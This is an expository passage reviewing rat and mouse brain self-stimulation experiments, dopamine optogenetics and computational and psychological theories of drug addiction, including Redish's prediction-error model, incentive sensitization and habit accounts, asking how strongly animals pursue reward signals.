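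In later experiments, rats had a pedal below the only opening in the box. Without current, they stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, just by looking out, and about five times an hour after that. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports a rate of 200 or more in the first hour with a rewarding electrode. At the best sites, a rat learned what the pedal did within a minute or two and then pressed it once or twice a second. The highest rates, up to 7,000 an hour, came from the midbrain. Electrodes at the back of the hypothalamus, a region that regulates hunger and other drives, often gave about 5,000, and some at the front of the forebrain gave only about 200. In an early survey of 76 electrode positions, rats worked for current at 36, avoided it at 11 and showed no interest either way at the rest.

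### Pressing to exhaustion and starving beside food

In popular accounts, the rats pressed until they collapsed, or starved to death with food beside them. Each claim is based on a real experiment, but the accounts usually omit the experimental conditions.

The first claim comes from tests in which Olds let rats press for 48 hours without a break. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then went back to pressing at the same rate. Olds says such animals continued for as long as their bodies allowed. But rats with electrodes in the forebrain slowed down. One pressed about 1,000 times an hour when it could press for one hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in total when it had a whole day. So whether a rat became sated depended on where the electrode was.

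The second claim goes back to *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation* (Routtenberg and Lindy, 1965). The rats in this experiment could get food only for a limited time each day, in a chamber where strong stimulation was also available. Rats that spent this time pressing the stimulation lever starved. They could not press for a few hours and eat afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show that a rat with constant access to food would starve itself.

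Olds also tried to measure how much pain a rat would endure to stimulate its brain. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, but then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more at another. Well-fed rats endured more painful shocks for brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food did for a meal. In some cases Olds judged the drive for stimulation to be at least twice as strong as a day's hunger.

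In a maze experiment by Olds, rats learned that the far end was worth reaching, much as rats running for food do. Their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on day one, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three days. They had received no current since the day before, so a lingering effect of the last burst can't explain the improvement. The maze therefore rules out an explanation that might account for pressing in a small box, where each burst of current could set off a momentary compulsion to press again.

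### What the current excites

An electrode excites whatever lies near its tip. Olds estimated that the current reached cells at least half a millimetre away. In a rat's brain, an area that size contains many kinds of neuron, as well as fibres passing through to other regions.

Some of these cells seem to belong to systems that normally deal with particular rewards. Hunger made rats press faster at some sites, and testosterone did at others. One castrated rat would press for a weak current when its testosterone was high, but when its testosterone was low it would not press even for a current more than three times as strong. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that every rat that ate when the experimenter switched on the current also stimulated itself at a high rate. The starving rats are more puzzling because current in this part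 of the brain can also make a full rat eat.

The most studied stimulation sites lie along the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres linking the midbrain and forebrain. Stimulation there resembles ordinary reward in some respects. Shizgal describes experiments in which stimulation both added to the rewarding effect of sweet or salty drinks and competed with those drinks. Unlike food or drink, stimulation leaves nothing in the stomach, which may be why rats don't tire of it as they tire of sugar.

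Drugs that strengthen dopamine signalling make rats work harder for the current, and drugs that weaken it make them work less, so dopamine seemed the obvious explanation. But the currents used in these experiments don't easily excite dopamine fibres, which are slow and uninsulated, and the fibres that carry the rewarding effect appear to include fast, insulated ones. For years the favoured explanation was that the current excites these fast fibres, which then excite the dopamine neurons.

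In 2020 Shizgal's group published evidence against that arrangement. They had rats work for light that excited dopamine neurons directly, and varied the strength of the light and how long the rats had to work for it. A drug that keeps released dopamine active for longer made the rats accept weaker light and made them willing to work longer for it. In an earlier experiment with electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, the same drug made rats willing to work longer for the current but did not make them accept weaker current. If the current worked by exciting dopamine neurons, the drug should have boosted its effect in the same way as it boosted the light's. The group proposed that dopamine neurons and the fast fibres are parallel routes whose signals meet only later, before the rat makes a decision.

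The self-stimulation experiments of the 1950s and 1960s are therefore weak evidence about dopamine specifically. But they do show that an animal will work hard, sometimes until it seriously harms itself, for brain activity without the food or mate that normally causes it.

### Stimulating dopamine neurons with light

Optogenetics removes much of this uncertainty, because the light affects only neurons that carry the added gene. In the first attempts, mice in one laboratory learned to press for light to the ventral tegmental area only if food came with it, whereas rats in another worked vigorously for the light.

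In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) used mice that were neither hungry nor thirsty and had never worked for a reward. Pressing one lever gave five seconds of laser light at 50 pulses per second. Control mice without the light-sensitive protein did not learn to press for the laser, but all eight mice with light-sensitive dopamine neurons came to prefer that lever. They showed no sign of having had enough, pressing just as often in a second one-hour session that began a few minutes after the first.

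When each stimulation required three presses instead of one, and then five, the mice pressed more and got about the same number of stimulations. When the researchers reversed the rule, so that the laser came on every ten seconds as long as the mouse left the lever alone, the mice pressed less. Both results indicate that the mice were responding, at least to some degree, to the effect of pressing.

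When the researchers switched off the laser, the mice immediately pressed less. Animals that press for food usually keep pressing for some time after the food stops. Olds's successors had seen the same abrupt drop with electrodes, and Rossi and colleagues say that nobody has a convincing explanation for it. The temporal-difference rule doesn't obviously explain it, because it corrects an estimate by the same fraction of the error whether the missing reward is food or light.

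In *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons*, Ilango, Kesner and colleagues (2014) let mice press for bursts of laser light that excited their dopamine neurons. The mice pressed more than 200 times in five minutes while the laser worked, and fewer than 50 times in five minutes once it had been off for a while. Five free bursts started them again. They often pressed while a burst was still going on, although this earned them nothing, and a forced wait of three seconds between bursts sharply reduced their pressing. Ilango and colleagues conclude that each burst briefly makes the next press more likely, and that the effect fades within about a second. On this view, the previous burst prompts some of the frantic pressing, so the mice look more determined than they are.

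The mice also did surprisingly little work for the laser. Six of them had earlier learned to press a lever 15 times for each food pellet, and made about 150 presses in five minutes. When 15 presses gave a laser burst instead, their pressing dropped to roughly the level of mice whose laser was off. The comparison favours food, because the mice were hungry while working for pellets and well fed while working for light. The bursts were also short, with 15 pulses each, compared with 250 in Rossi's experiment, where mice kept pressing when each burst took five presses. Still, the result doesn't fit the popular picture of animals unable to stop stimulating their own dopamine neurons.

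### What is the animal after?

The laser or current may act as a false prediction error, which raises the estimated value of pressing whether or not the animal wants the burst. Shizgal describes the rat on this account as "the victim of a hallucination of value".

This account predicts that, after enough practice, an animal should value weak and strong stimulation equally. In the juice example, the error shrinks as the estimate rises, so the estimate settles at 1. But if each stimulation forces an error of 1 however high the estimate already is, the estimate keeps rising. With a learning rate of 0.5, it goes to 0.5, then 1, then 1.5, and so on until it reaches whatever limit the brain imposes. Weak stimulation would take longer than strong stimulation to reach that limit, but both would eventually get there. However, Shizgal points out that rats with long experience of electrical stimulation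 still choose the stronger current.

This is compatible with the account if the brain learns to expect the current and sends the dopamine neurons an inhibitory signal that cancels its effect. The prediction error would then shrink to zero, as it does with juice, and the value estimate would settle at a level that depends on the strength of the current. Cancelling the effect should be much harder when light excites the dopamine neurons directly, so stimulation with light is a better test.

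A second possibility is that the animal likes how the stimulation feels. Rossi and colleagues tested this by letting four mice keep the laser on by holding down a lever. If dopamine release felt good from moment to moment, the mice should have learned to hold the lever longer, but their presses grew shorter. The researchers took this as evidence against immediate pleasure, but allowed that the mice might feel pleasure after a delay or in response to a sudden change in dopamine. Four mice are too few to settle the question, but the result fits an error signal fairly well, because an error reflects a change and prolonging it has no obvious benefit.

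Animals might also come to recognise and expect the stimulation, as they would a particular food. Samuel Millard and colleagues reported in 2024 that this depends on how fast the dopamine neurons fire. Stimulation at 20 pulses per second, close to the firing rate during a natural prediction error, kept rats working only when every response earned a burst, and cues that predicted it did not become valuable. At 50 pulses per second, the rats worked much harder and appeared to represent the stimulation as a specific reward that they were working to get. Rossi's mice also received 50 pulses per second, so they may have been pursuing the stimulation as a specific reward too.

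That would mean an animal can learn about other things from a burst of natural size without wanting the burst itself, but will pursue an unnaturally strong one. Frequency can't be the only explanation, though, because the mice in the next two experiments worked hard for bursts at 20 pulses per second.

### Fat or stimulation

A mouse given only a lever that delivers stimulation can choose only whether to press it. In *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards*, Pascoli, Python and colleagues (2026) gave mice an attractive alternative to stimulation and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens as the mice learned about both.

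Each training trial began with a two-second light or tone that indicated which reward was available. A lever then came out, and five seconds after pressing it, the mouse received either a drop of a rich fat solution or a short stimulation of its own dopamine neurons (two bursts of five pulses). The mice were not hungry. Once they had learned both tasks, they faced choice trials in which both signals appeared together, both levers came out, and the mouse received the reward for whichever lever it pressed first.

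When the reward was a drop of fat, the dopamine response moved from the drop to the cue, as in the juice table. With the laser, a response to the cue also developed, but the response at delivery remained because the light still forced the neurons to fire. If the laser failed to come on, dopamine dipped at the moment it was due. So the mice's brains had learned to expect the laser, but this expectation did not cancel its effect.

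Of 68 mice, 39.7% preferred the fat, 19.1% preferred the laser stimulation and 41.2% had no clear preference. In trained mice, the laser produced far more dopamine at delivery than the fat did, so an animal that went for the larger burst would have picked the laser. The amount released at delivery did not predict which reward a mouse would choose. Mice tended to choose the reward whose cue produced the larger rise in dopamine, with a correlation of 0.55.

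If the cue response reflects the value estimate, as the error at the tone does in the juice table, then the mice probably chose the option with the higher estimated value and differed in what they had learned the laser was worth. This is evidence against the idea that mice seek dopamine release as such. It leaves open whether they seek reward in the wider sense, because the taste of fat presumably produces reward signals other than dopamine. The researchers recorded the cue response but did not change it directly, so it may reflect the preference without causing it.

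In 27 mice, they strengthened the laser stimulation from two bursts to 30. Six mice (22.2%) kept choosing fat, 14 (51.8%) switched to the laser, and seven (25.9%) preferred the laser both before and after the change. The dopamine response to the laser cue had been slightly smaller than the response to the fat cue, and it rose to about four times as large. The mice's choices still followed the dopamine response to the cues rather than the release at delivery.

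The value estimate did not grow without limit, although the false-error account predicts that it would. Another 29 mice had more than 500 further training trials over a month, with the short stimulation and the fat. The laser produced a burst of dopamine every time, but the cue response did not grow, and the mice did not come to prefer the laser. Those with no preference at the start shifted slightly towards fat. So something missing from the simplest version of the rule limits how much value an animal attaches to a signal that prediction can't cancel. The size of a mouse's dopamine response to its first rewards also did not predict its later response to the cue.

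### Cocaine in place of the laser

Pascoli and colleagues repeated the choice with cocaine, which raises dopamine for minutes. Pressing the lever now infused the drug into a vein. At a high dose, 55.1% of 49 mice preferred cocaine and the rest preferred fat. At a lower dose, the researchers identified groups among 25 mice, none of which preferred cocaine as a group.

| Alternative to the fat | Mice | Preferred fat | No clear preference | Preferred the alternative |
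|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short stimulation | 68 | 39.7% | 41.2% | 19.1% |
| Long stimulation, after trials with short | 27 | 22.2% | none | 77.8% |
| Low dose of cocaine | 25 | 60% | 40% | none |
| High dose of cocaine | 49 | 44.9% | none | 55.1% |

Here too, the difference between the cue responses predicted which reward a mouse chose, but the dopamine released after delivery did not. On average, the cocaine cue produced a response 2.4 times as large as the fat cue did, yet some mice with a larger response to the cocaine cue still chose the fat. Other factors also affect the decision, such as the several seconds cocaine takes to reach the brain and the walk the mouse has to make to collect the fat.

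Another 29 mice chose first between fat and the short laser stimulation, then between fat and the high dose of cocaine. Of these, 48.3% preferred fat both times, 37.9% switched from fat to cocaine, and 13.8% preferred the artificial reward both times. The more a mouse preferred the stimulation, the more it tended to prefer cocaine later (correlation 0.69). This suggests that individuals differ in how they value artificial rewards generally, more than in how they react to one particular drug. Other laboratories have found similar variation in rats that choose between drugs and sweets.

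### Persisting despite foot shocks

The most demanding tests add a punishment. Pascoli and colleagues took 27 mice that all preferred long laser stimulation to fat, then gave them a mild half-second foot shock every third time they chose the laser. Two-thirds switched to fat and one-third stayed with the laser. The dopamine response to the laser cue fell relative to the fat cue only in the mice that switched. The researchers interpret the lack of a fall in the others as a failure to update the laser's value. But even under the threat of shock, the average response to the laser cue remained above the response to the fat cue, so a mouse can evidently turn down an option whose cue still triggers a strong dopamine response.

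When the laser was the only reward available, 52 of 124 mice kept working for it despite the shocks, and 72 mostly stopped. A mouse's choice between fat and a laser that came with shocks predicted which group it would join, as 86% of the mice that stuck with the laser in that test also persisted when it was the only reward. A liking for a low dose of cocaine also predicted persistence. How fast a mouse had pressed beforehand and how strongly it preferred the laser to fat without shocks did not. Between 10% and 15% of the persistent mice took the fat when they had the option, so some of what looks like compulsion may come from the lack of another reward.

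The same laboratory had reported in 2018 that only some mice keep pressing despite the shocks. Those mice had stronger connections from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps to weigh outcomes, to the dorsal striatum. Artificially strengthening these connections made mice that had given up press again, and weakening them in persistent mice had the opposite effect.

In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that 19 of 38 mice persisted in one experiment, 6 of 20 in each of two groups in another, and 12 of 24 in a third. Their clustering software sorted mice by comparing them with one another, not against a fixed level of persistence, so the exact shares mean less than the fact that mice differ. Persistent and non-persistent mice worked equally hard when stimulation took increasing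 effort to get, and were equally sensitive to pain on a hot plate. The persistent mice had responded more during training, which Yang and colleagues think may reflect stronger habits, though this conflicts with what Pascoli and colleagues found.

In persistent mice, neurons in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to detect threats, responded less to the shock than in the other mice. When the researchers used a drug to quieten these neurons in one group, the number of mice that persisted rose from 6 of 20 to 16. When they activated the neurons in another group, the number fell from 12 of 24 to 7, which could be due to chance, although the persistent mice did take fewer stimulations. Neither treatment changed how much the mice worked for the laser when there were no shocks. So a mouse may persist because the shock has too little effect on it, even if it wants the laser no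 more than other mice do.

These results don't support a general rule that learners pursue the signal once they can reach it. Pascoli's mice had almost identical genes, and the laser released similar amounts of dopamine in all of them, yet their choices ranged from always taking fat to always taking the laser. Most behaved as if they had at most a weak wireheading drive, since they worked for the signal when it required little sacrifice, and many gave it up for a drop of fat or to avoid a mild shock. The mice that accepted the shocks came closer to showing a strong drive, but the shocks were mild, and the researchers did not keep increasing them to find out when these mice would stop. The only animals here that pursued stimulation until they died were Routtenberg and Lindy's rats, and their electrodes excited much more than dopamine neurons.

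## How addictive drugs distort value learning

Many drugs raise dopamine chemically. Cocaine slows the removal of released dopamine, nicotine makes dopamine neurons fire in bursts, and heroin acts on these neurons indirectly. Keiflin and Janak (2015), in *Dopamine Prediction Errors in Reward Learning and Addiction*, add amphetamines, cannabinoids and alcohol to the list. A drug also produces an experience, so drug-taking is harder to interpret than pressing a lever for laser light. A person might take heroin for the feeling, to end withdrawal, out of habit, or because their brain has come to overvalue it.

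Addiction has no agreed definition (Redish, 2021, *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*). Most of the theories try to explain compulsive use, in which people keep taking a drug despite punishment or other harm.

### A surge that learning cannot cancel

In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), the neuroscientist David Redish worked out what a drug would do to a temporal-difference learner if it interfered with the prediction error. The model assumes that a drug adds a surge, D, and that no prediction can push the error below D:

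> prediction error = the larger of (reward + discount × next value − current value + D) and D

The drug also brings an ordinary reward, which the learner can predict just as it predicts food. In the model, people first take the drug for this reward and later can't stop because of the dopamine surge.

Suppose a meal and a drug dose each bring a reward of 1, and a different cue precedes each. D is 0.2 for the drug and 0 for the food, the learning rate is 0.5, and there is no discounting.

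| Meal or dose | Error at the food | Value of the food cue afterwards | Error at the drug | Value of the drug cue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.3 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.94 | 0.2 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 20 | almost 0 | 1.00 | 0.2 | 2.75 |

The value of the food cue levels off at 1. The value of the drug cue passes 1 on the third dose, and from the fourth dose on the error stays at 0.2, so each dose adds 0.1 to the cue's value. If a meal worth 2 were also available, the drug cue's value would exceed that of the meal's cue on the 13th dose, although the drug's ordinary reward is only 1. Redish calls this irrational because the learner turns down a larger reward for a smaller one.

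The result depends more on the lower limit on the error than on the surge. If the drug only added 0.2 to each error, the error would reach zero once the drug cue was worth 1.2, and the drug would act like a slightly better meal. The model therefore depends on the claim that the brain can't learn to cancel the surge.

Redish's own simulations used a much smaller surge, 0.025, so the simulated learner took hundreds of choices to come to prefer the drug. Even then, it sometimes chose an alternative reward if that reward was large enough, but the more often it had taken the drug, the larger the alternative had to be. Redish suggests that this is why treatment programmes that pay people in vouchers for staying off cocaine are only partly effective. The model predicts that vouchers will work best early in drug use.

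The simulated drug user was also less sensitive to the price of drugs than to the price of natural rewards. As Redish raised the cost of each choice, drug choices fell only about half as steeply as choices of natural rewards, and the gap should widen with use. An older economic theory by Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy treats addicts as people who maximise value over time but discount the long-term benefits of quitting. According to Redish, that theory predicts that drug users will respond to drug prices much as they respond to other prices.

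### Testing the model

The model predicts that a trained animal's brain will produce two dopamine signals, one in response to the cue and another in response to the drug. In 2003, Paul Phillips and colleagues had already found both in rats that had learned to associate a sound and light with cocaine. Keiflin and Janak review later measurements that also show the dopamine response to cocaine persisting after the animal has learned to expect it. The response is about the same whether the rat takes the cocaine itself or an experimenter gives it.

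However, the actual dopamine response to cocaine is less tidy than the surge in the model. An injection sets off a delayed, drawn-out series of dopamine bursts that don't line up clearly with anything the rat does. A burst can strengthen the right cue only if it comes at the right time, so even if the bursts persist, that doesn't prove they keep adding to the cue's learned value.

Blocking experiments can test behaviourally whether every dose of a drug forces a prediction error. If it does, an animal that already expects the drug should still learn about an added cue, as rats did when Steinberg and colleagues stimulated their dopamine neurons as expected sugar arrived.

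In 2007 Leigh Panlilio and colleagues reported that learning with cocaine showed ordinary blocking, contrary to Redish's prediction. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, objected that cocaine was a poor drug for testing the prediction. Cocaine makes each release of dopamine last longer but can reduce the firing of dopamine neurons, whereas nicotine makes them fire in bursts, as a natural prediction error does. However, Keiflin and Janak cite recordings from awake rats in which cocaine increased burst firing, which weakens this objection.

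Jaffe and colleagues ran the test with nicotine, using 134 rats. Some rats received food pellets and others received nicotine infusions. For ten days, half of each group got the reward together with a first cue, and the other half got the cue and the reward at separate times. For the next four days, every rat got the reward with a second cue. The rats could then press two levers, one that only turned on the second cue and one that did nothing.

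Among the rats trained with food, those that had not learned to expect it from the first cue made 69% of their presses on the lever for the second cue. Those that had learned made 59%, so the first cue had blocked some learning about the second. Among the nicotine rats, the figures were 55% and 57%, and neither group did reliably better than the roughly 50% expected of rats indifferent to the cue. Even the nicotine rats with nothing to block their learning had hardly learned about the second cue, so the similar scores are little evidence that blocking was absent.

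The researchers give more weight to the seven rats that had responded most to the first nicotine cue. These rats made 91% of their presses for the first cue and 74% for the second, a drop that was not statistically significant. With only seven animals, a real drop could easily fail to reach significance.

Redish's model also implies that animals can't learn that a dose of cocaine is worse than they expected, because the prediction error after a drug is never negative. Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*. They trained rats on two levers that each delivered a large dose, then cut the dose on one of them. The rats came to prefer the lever that still delivered the large dose, as they would have with food.

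In the 2004 paper, Redish already called it "highly unlikely" that values would grow forever, because the brain compensates for heavy drug use. In one version of the simulation, each dose reduced dopamine's effect by 1%, which kept all the values finite and changed the other results little.

*A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) models the compensation more fully. The learner measures rewards against a baseline, and long exposure to the drug raises that baseline. In the worked example, a rise of 0.2 would offset the surge of 0.2, and the value of the drug cue would stop growing. The revised model allows for blocking with cocaine and explains why long-term users become more impulsive about other rewards. The mice's estimate for the laser also stopped growing over 500 extra trials, which suggests that some such limit exists.

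Even a revised model of this kind does not easily explain differences between individuals. In *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum*, Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues (2022) let 35 mice take cocaine for 15 days and then added a brief foot shock to every third dose. Eight mice kept taking cocaine as before, and 27 cut down sharply. Until the shocks began, the two groups had taken the same amount of cocaine and been willing to work equally hard for it. If every dose adds a fixed amount of value, mice with the same history should have placed about the same value on the drug.

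The researchers also examined the connections from the orbitofrontal cortex to the dorsal striatum. By the end of the initial training, cocaine had strengthened the connections onto D1 neurons in all the mice they sampled. In the mice that persisted, the connections onto D2 neurons were strong as well, but this change appeared only after the shocks began. In the mice that gave up, the strengthening onto D1 neurons had disappeared. The cause of compulsive use in these mice therefore seems to develop partly during the punishment, and not only through the build-up of earlier doses.

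A weaker version of Redish's core idea is still supported. Drugs cause dopamine signals that prediction fails to cancel, and these signals probably inflate the value of cues somewhat. But animals can still learn that a dose is worse than expected, and a growing value estimate can't by itself explain who becomes addicted.

### "Wanting" more without liking more

The model also explains relapse poorly, as Redish acknowledges. In a temporal-difference learner, a cue loses its value when the drug stops following it, yet many people relapse months or years after detoxification.

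Robinson and Berridge's incentive-sensitization theory was designed partly to explain relapse. In the 1980s, researchers found that some effects of a drug grow with repeated use, instead of shrinking as they do in tolerance. A rat that receives the same dose of amphetamine on several occasions becomes more active each time, and its brain releases more dopamine. This change, called sensitization, can last for months or years. The theory holds that sensitization makes susceptible people "want" the drug more when they encounter its cues, without making them like it more.

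Drugs could make the brain's dopamine circuits more reactive by strengthening the inputs to dopamine neurons. Keiflin and Janak describe an experiment in which the excitatory connections onto these neurons were still stronger than normal three months after rats took cocaine. A similar change in rats that worked for food lasted only a week.

This is a different fault from the one in Redish's model, where a faulty error signal gradually writes too high a value into memory. In incentive sensitization, the memory might be accurate, but the brain overreacts to the cue. Redish notes that "wanting" corresponds closely to the value estimate in a temporal-difference model, so the two accounts can look alike. They differ when the pull of a cue changes without any new learning. According to *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, stress, hunger and excitement can all make the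 same cue more powerful. Craving also depends on the situation, and flight attendants who smoke typically crave a cigarette towards the end of a long flight but not in the middle. A single stored number for the value of a cigarette would not rise as the plane descends, though a more elaborate model could learn different values for different stages of the flight.

Early evidence that "wanting" and liking are separate came from rats' facial reactions to taste. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. Berridge and colleagues expected drugs that block dopamine to weaken the reaction to sugar, but the reaction stayed the same. The researchers then destroyed 98% to 99% of the dopamine in rats' striatum. The rats never ate or drank voluntarily again, but they still licked their lips when sugar solution reached their mouths. They could also learn to dislike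 a taste they had previously liked. In other experiments, stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more eagerly without increasing their signs of enjoyment.

In an experiment in the psychologist Marian Fischman's laboratory, cocaine users could press either of two buttons for an infusion. On one day, one button gave salt water and the other gave a dose of cocaine too small to feel or to affect the heart. The users said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they were pressing them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Opioid users in a similar experiment worked for a dose of morphine they took to be a placebo, but did not work for a real placebo.

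These users can't have been pursuing a pleasure they didn't feel. They probably weren't planning to raise a signal in their brains either, because they didn't believe the button did anything. Dopamine might still have strengthened the habit of pressing it. Robinson and Berridge interpret the result as "wanting" without awareness, but it also fits a simple learner that repeats whatever an error signal has reinforced.

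*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* regards the split between wanting and liking as a departure from the norm, often caused by artificial interference with dopamine. On that view, people normally want things because of how rewarding they are, and drugs break that link, so we can learn little about ordinary motivation from the split.

Other critics argue that addiction involves too little dopamine activity rather than too much. Brain scans of people with addictions often show fewer D2 receptors, and researchers such as Nora Volkow and George Koob link a weakened dopamine system to a loss of pleasure. Robinson and Berridge reply that the drop in receptors may result from heavy use rather than cause it, and that some of the same people show unusually strong brain responses to drug cues. They also argue that scans can miss sensitization because people don't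 expect to take drugs in a hospital scanner. In one study, users who prepared their own cocaine with their usual equipment did show the heightened dopamine response. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute because a defender can blame the setting for any scan that finds no sensitization. The theory is also less certain to fit every drug, and *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* examines heroin and similar drugs.

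If the theory is even partly right, an addict is a poor example of a learner that pursues its own reward, because the addict is drawn to the cue and the act of taking the drug. Robinson and Berridge mention cocaine users who search the floor for pebbles that look like lumps of the drug, which they call "chasing ghosts". A pebble provides neither pleasure nor drug-induced dopamine, so someone who chose actions for the signal they would produce should lose interest after picking up the first few. The theory predicts that a pebble will keep attracting these users as long as it looks like cocaine.

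### Habit and internal balance

According to Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins's habit account, drug-taking begins as a deliberate action and gradually becomes automatic as control shifts from the ventral to the dorsal striatum. Eventually, a cue triggers the action even if the person no longer values the result. The standard test is to make the reward less attractive while the animal is away from the lever, then see whether it presses less when it returns, as it should if it is acting on the reward's current value. An animal acting from habit should press as much as before.

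One such experiment used two groups of seven rats that had learned to take cocaine. The researchers made one group ill after cocaine, so that the drug lost its appeal, and made the other ill at separate times from the cocaine. After 30 days without the drug, both groups pressed the lever equally often back in the old chamber, as expected if they were acting from habit. But the rats that associated cocaine with illness pressed less when a signal came on that had meant cocaine was available. The same animal could therefore act from habit in one situation and pursue the drug in another.

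Robinson and Berridge doubt that habit can explain much of addiction. Buying illegal drugs means finding money, locating a dealer and negotiating, which pose different problems from day to day. Habits also tend to take over when people aren't paying attention, which is nothing like an overpowering urge. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie, for example, was once telling a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid smoking when the visitor pointed out that he was smoking. Everitt and colleagues have suggested that addictive habits have a special "Must Do!" quality, but Robinson and Berridge respond that this reintroduces strong motivation under another name.

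Hogarth (2020), in *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, goes further, arguing that addicted people mostly choose drugs because they expect them to be worth it, especially when they feel bad. People who are more dependent choose drugs over other rewards more often and will pay more for them, and bad moods and withdrawal make them choose drugs even more often. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* similarly objects that temporal-difference models treat addiction as a compulsion caused by faulty dopamine prediction errors, which may not match what addicted people experience.

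In the homeostatic account of Mehdi Keramati, Boris Gutkin and colleagues, an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body's internal state closer to a set point, as water does for a thirsty animal. A dose of cocaine is then rewarding when the cocaine level in the body is low, but not when it is already high. Heavy use raises the set point, so the animal needs more of the drug to reach it.

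This account explains why animals regulate their drug intake, which Redish lists among the things the original 2004 model leaves out. The 35 mice that took cocaine clearly regulated theirs. Their intake settled after three days, and when the number of presses per dose went from one to two and then to three, they pressed more and took the same amount. Redish's model can explain why they kept taking the drug when each dose required more presses. But if the value of pressing had been rising with every dose, they should also have taken more as the days went by, and the five-hour sessions left them plenty of time to do so.

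The set point is supposed to move most in animals that can take the drug for many hours a day. Rats with six hours of daily access to cocaine increase their intake, while those with one hour usually don't. Yet Robinson and Berridge report that rats develop stronger addiction-like behaviour when they take cocaine in short binges with enforced pauses than when they take it continuously in long sessions. Human users also tend to binge. These effects of binge use are hard to explain if addiction comes from keeping the drug level high.

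The older idea that people take drugs mainly to escape withdrawal has a similar weakness. Cocaine withdrawal is often mild and brief, and people relapse long after it ends. Many users take drugs to relieve distress, but relieving it evidently doesn't cure the addiction.

### Cocaine against sugar, grain and company

Most of the early experiments gave animals no rewarding alternative to the drug. In 2007 Magalie Lenoir and colleagues let rats choose between an infusion of cocaine and a calorie-free drink sweetened with saccharin, and 94% of the rats preferred the saccharin. Larger doses of cocaine did not reverse the preference, and rats that had already escalated their cocaine intake still mostly chose the sweet drink.

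The simplest interpretation is that most rats don't value cocaine very much, even though they press for it often when they have no alternative. Redish's model can explain why inexperienced rats prefer the sweet drink, since a large enough alternative reward outweighs the drug. It has more difficulty explaining this preference in rats that have taken a lot of cocaine, because its central prediction is that the drug's value rises with every dose.

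The rats' preference for saccharin over cocaine may partly reflect timing, since saccharin reaches the tongue immediately, cocaine takes seconds to reach the brain, and animals strongly prefer rewards that come sooner. The rats also had long pauses between choices, so they were not choosing in the middle of a binge. The result depends on the rewards offered, too, since slightly more than half of the mice that chose between fat and a high dose of cocaine took the cocaine.

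*Conditioned stimuli associated with cocaine* points to a deeper problem with using choice to measure addiction. Rats learned to press for cocaine and for grain pellets, each with its own light and sound. Given a choice, they took the grain on about 70% to 80% of trials. The researchers then stopped delivering either reward until the rats gave up pressing, and brought back only the lights and sounds. The rats now pressed more for the cocaine cue than for the grain cue, and did so again in tests three and eight weeks later.

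An ordinary value estimate should rank the two rewards the same way in both tests. The reversal fits incentive sensitization better, because the cocaine cue had become more attractive than the rats' willingness to give things up for cocaine would predict. It may also help explain how someone who sincerely prefers to stay off a drug can still relapse on seeing a familiar street corner.

In 2018 Marco Venniro and colleagues offered rats company, rather than food, as an alternative to a drug. Pressing one lever opened a door to another rat, and pressing the other delivered methamphetamine or heroin. The rats overwhelmingly chose company, including those with high scores on tests meant to resemble the diagnosis of addiction in people. But more rats went back to the drug when the door opened only after a delay, or when the researchers punished the choice of company with a shock. A rat's addiction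 score did not predict whether it would go back.

*Preventive Strength of Dyadic Social Interaction* describes a related effect in mice that had come to prefer a place where they had received cocaine. Four 15-minute meetings with another mouse in a different place abolished the preference and protected against its return, but four more cocaine sessions overcame that protection. The mice did not choose directly between cocaine and company, so the experiment shows only that the attraction of a place can shift either way with more experience.

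Rats don't face arrest, debt or loneliness, and most addicted people can't find company as easily as pressing a lever to open a door. The experiments therefore can't show that drug users would stop if they had better options. But they make it hard to argue that an animal that has felt the drug signal values it above everything else. The rats chose a minute with another rat over methamphetamine, which a learner with a strong wireheading drive would not do.

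### Wants that come after the first dose

In Redish's equation, D has no effect until the learner takes the drug. Before the first dose, the drug cue in the worked example has a value of 0, whether D is 0.2 or 20. The learner is therefore no more likely to try a drug that causes a huge surge than one that causes none. It becomes attached to the drug only because it happened to take it and the surge then changed its estimates.

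A learner that planned to obtain the signal would behave differently. It would have to believe that the signal exists and that a certain action raises it, and want the signal enough to take that action before any dose had altered its values. D would then matter before the first dose, and a drug known to cause a larger surge would be more tempting to someone who had never taken it. These conditions concern the learner's policy and beliefs, whereas Redish's model describes damage to the critic. Incentive sensitization does not describe such planning either, because the cues become so powerful only after repeated exposure to the drug.

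Addicted people plan, sometimes elaborately, but someone who crosses a city to find heroin may want the drug or the relief it brings without aiming at any signal in the brain. Even a user who knows what dopamine is and says they are chasing it may have acquired that desire from earlier doses.

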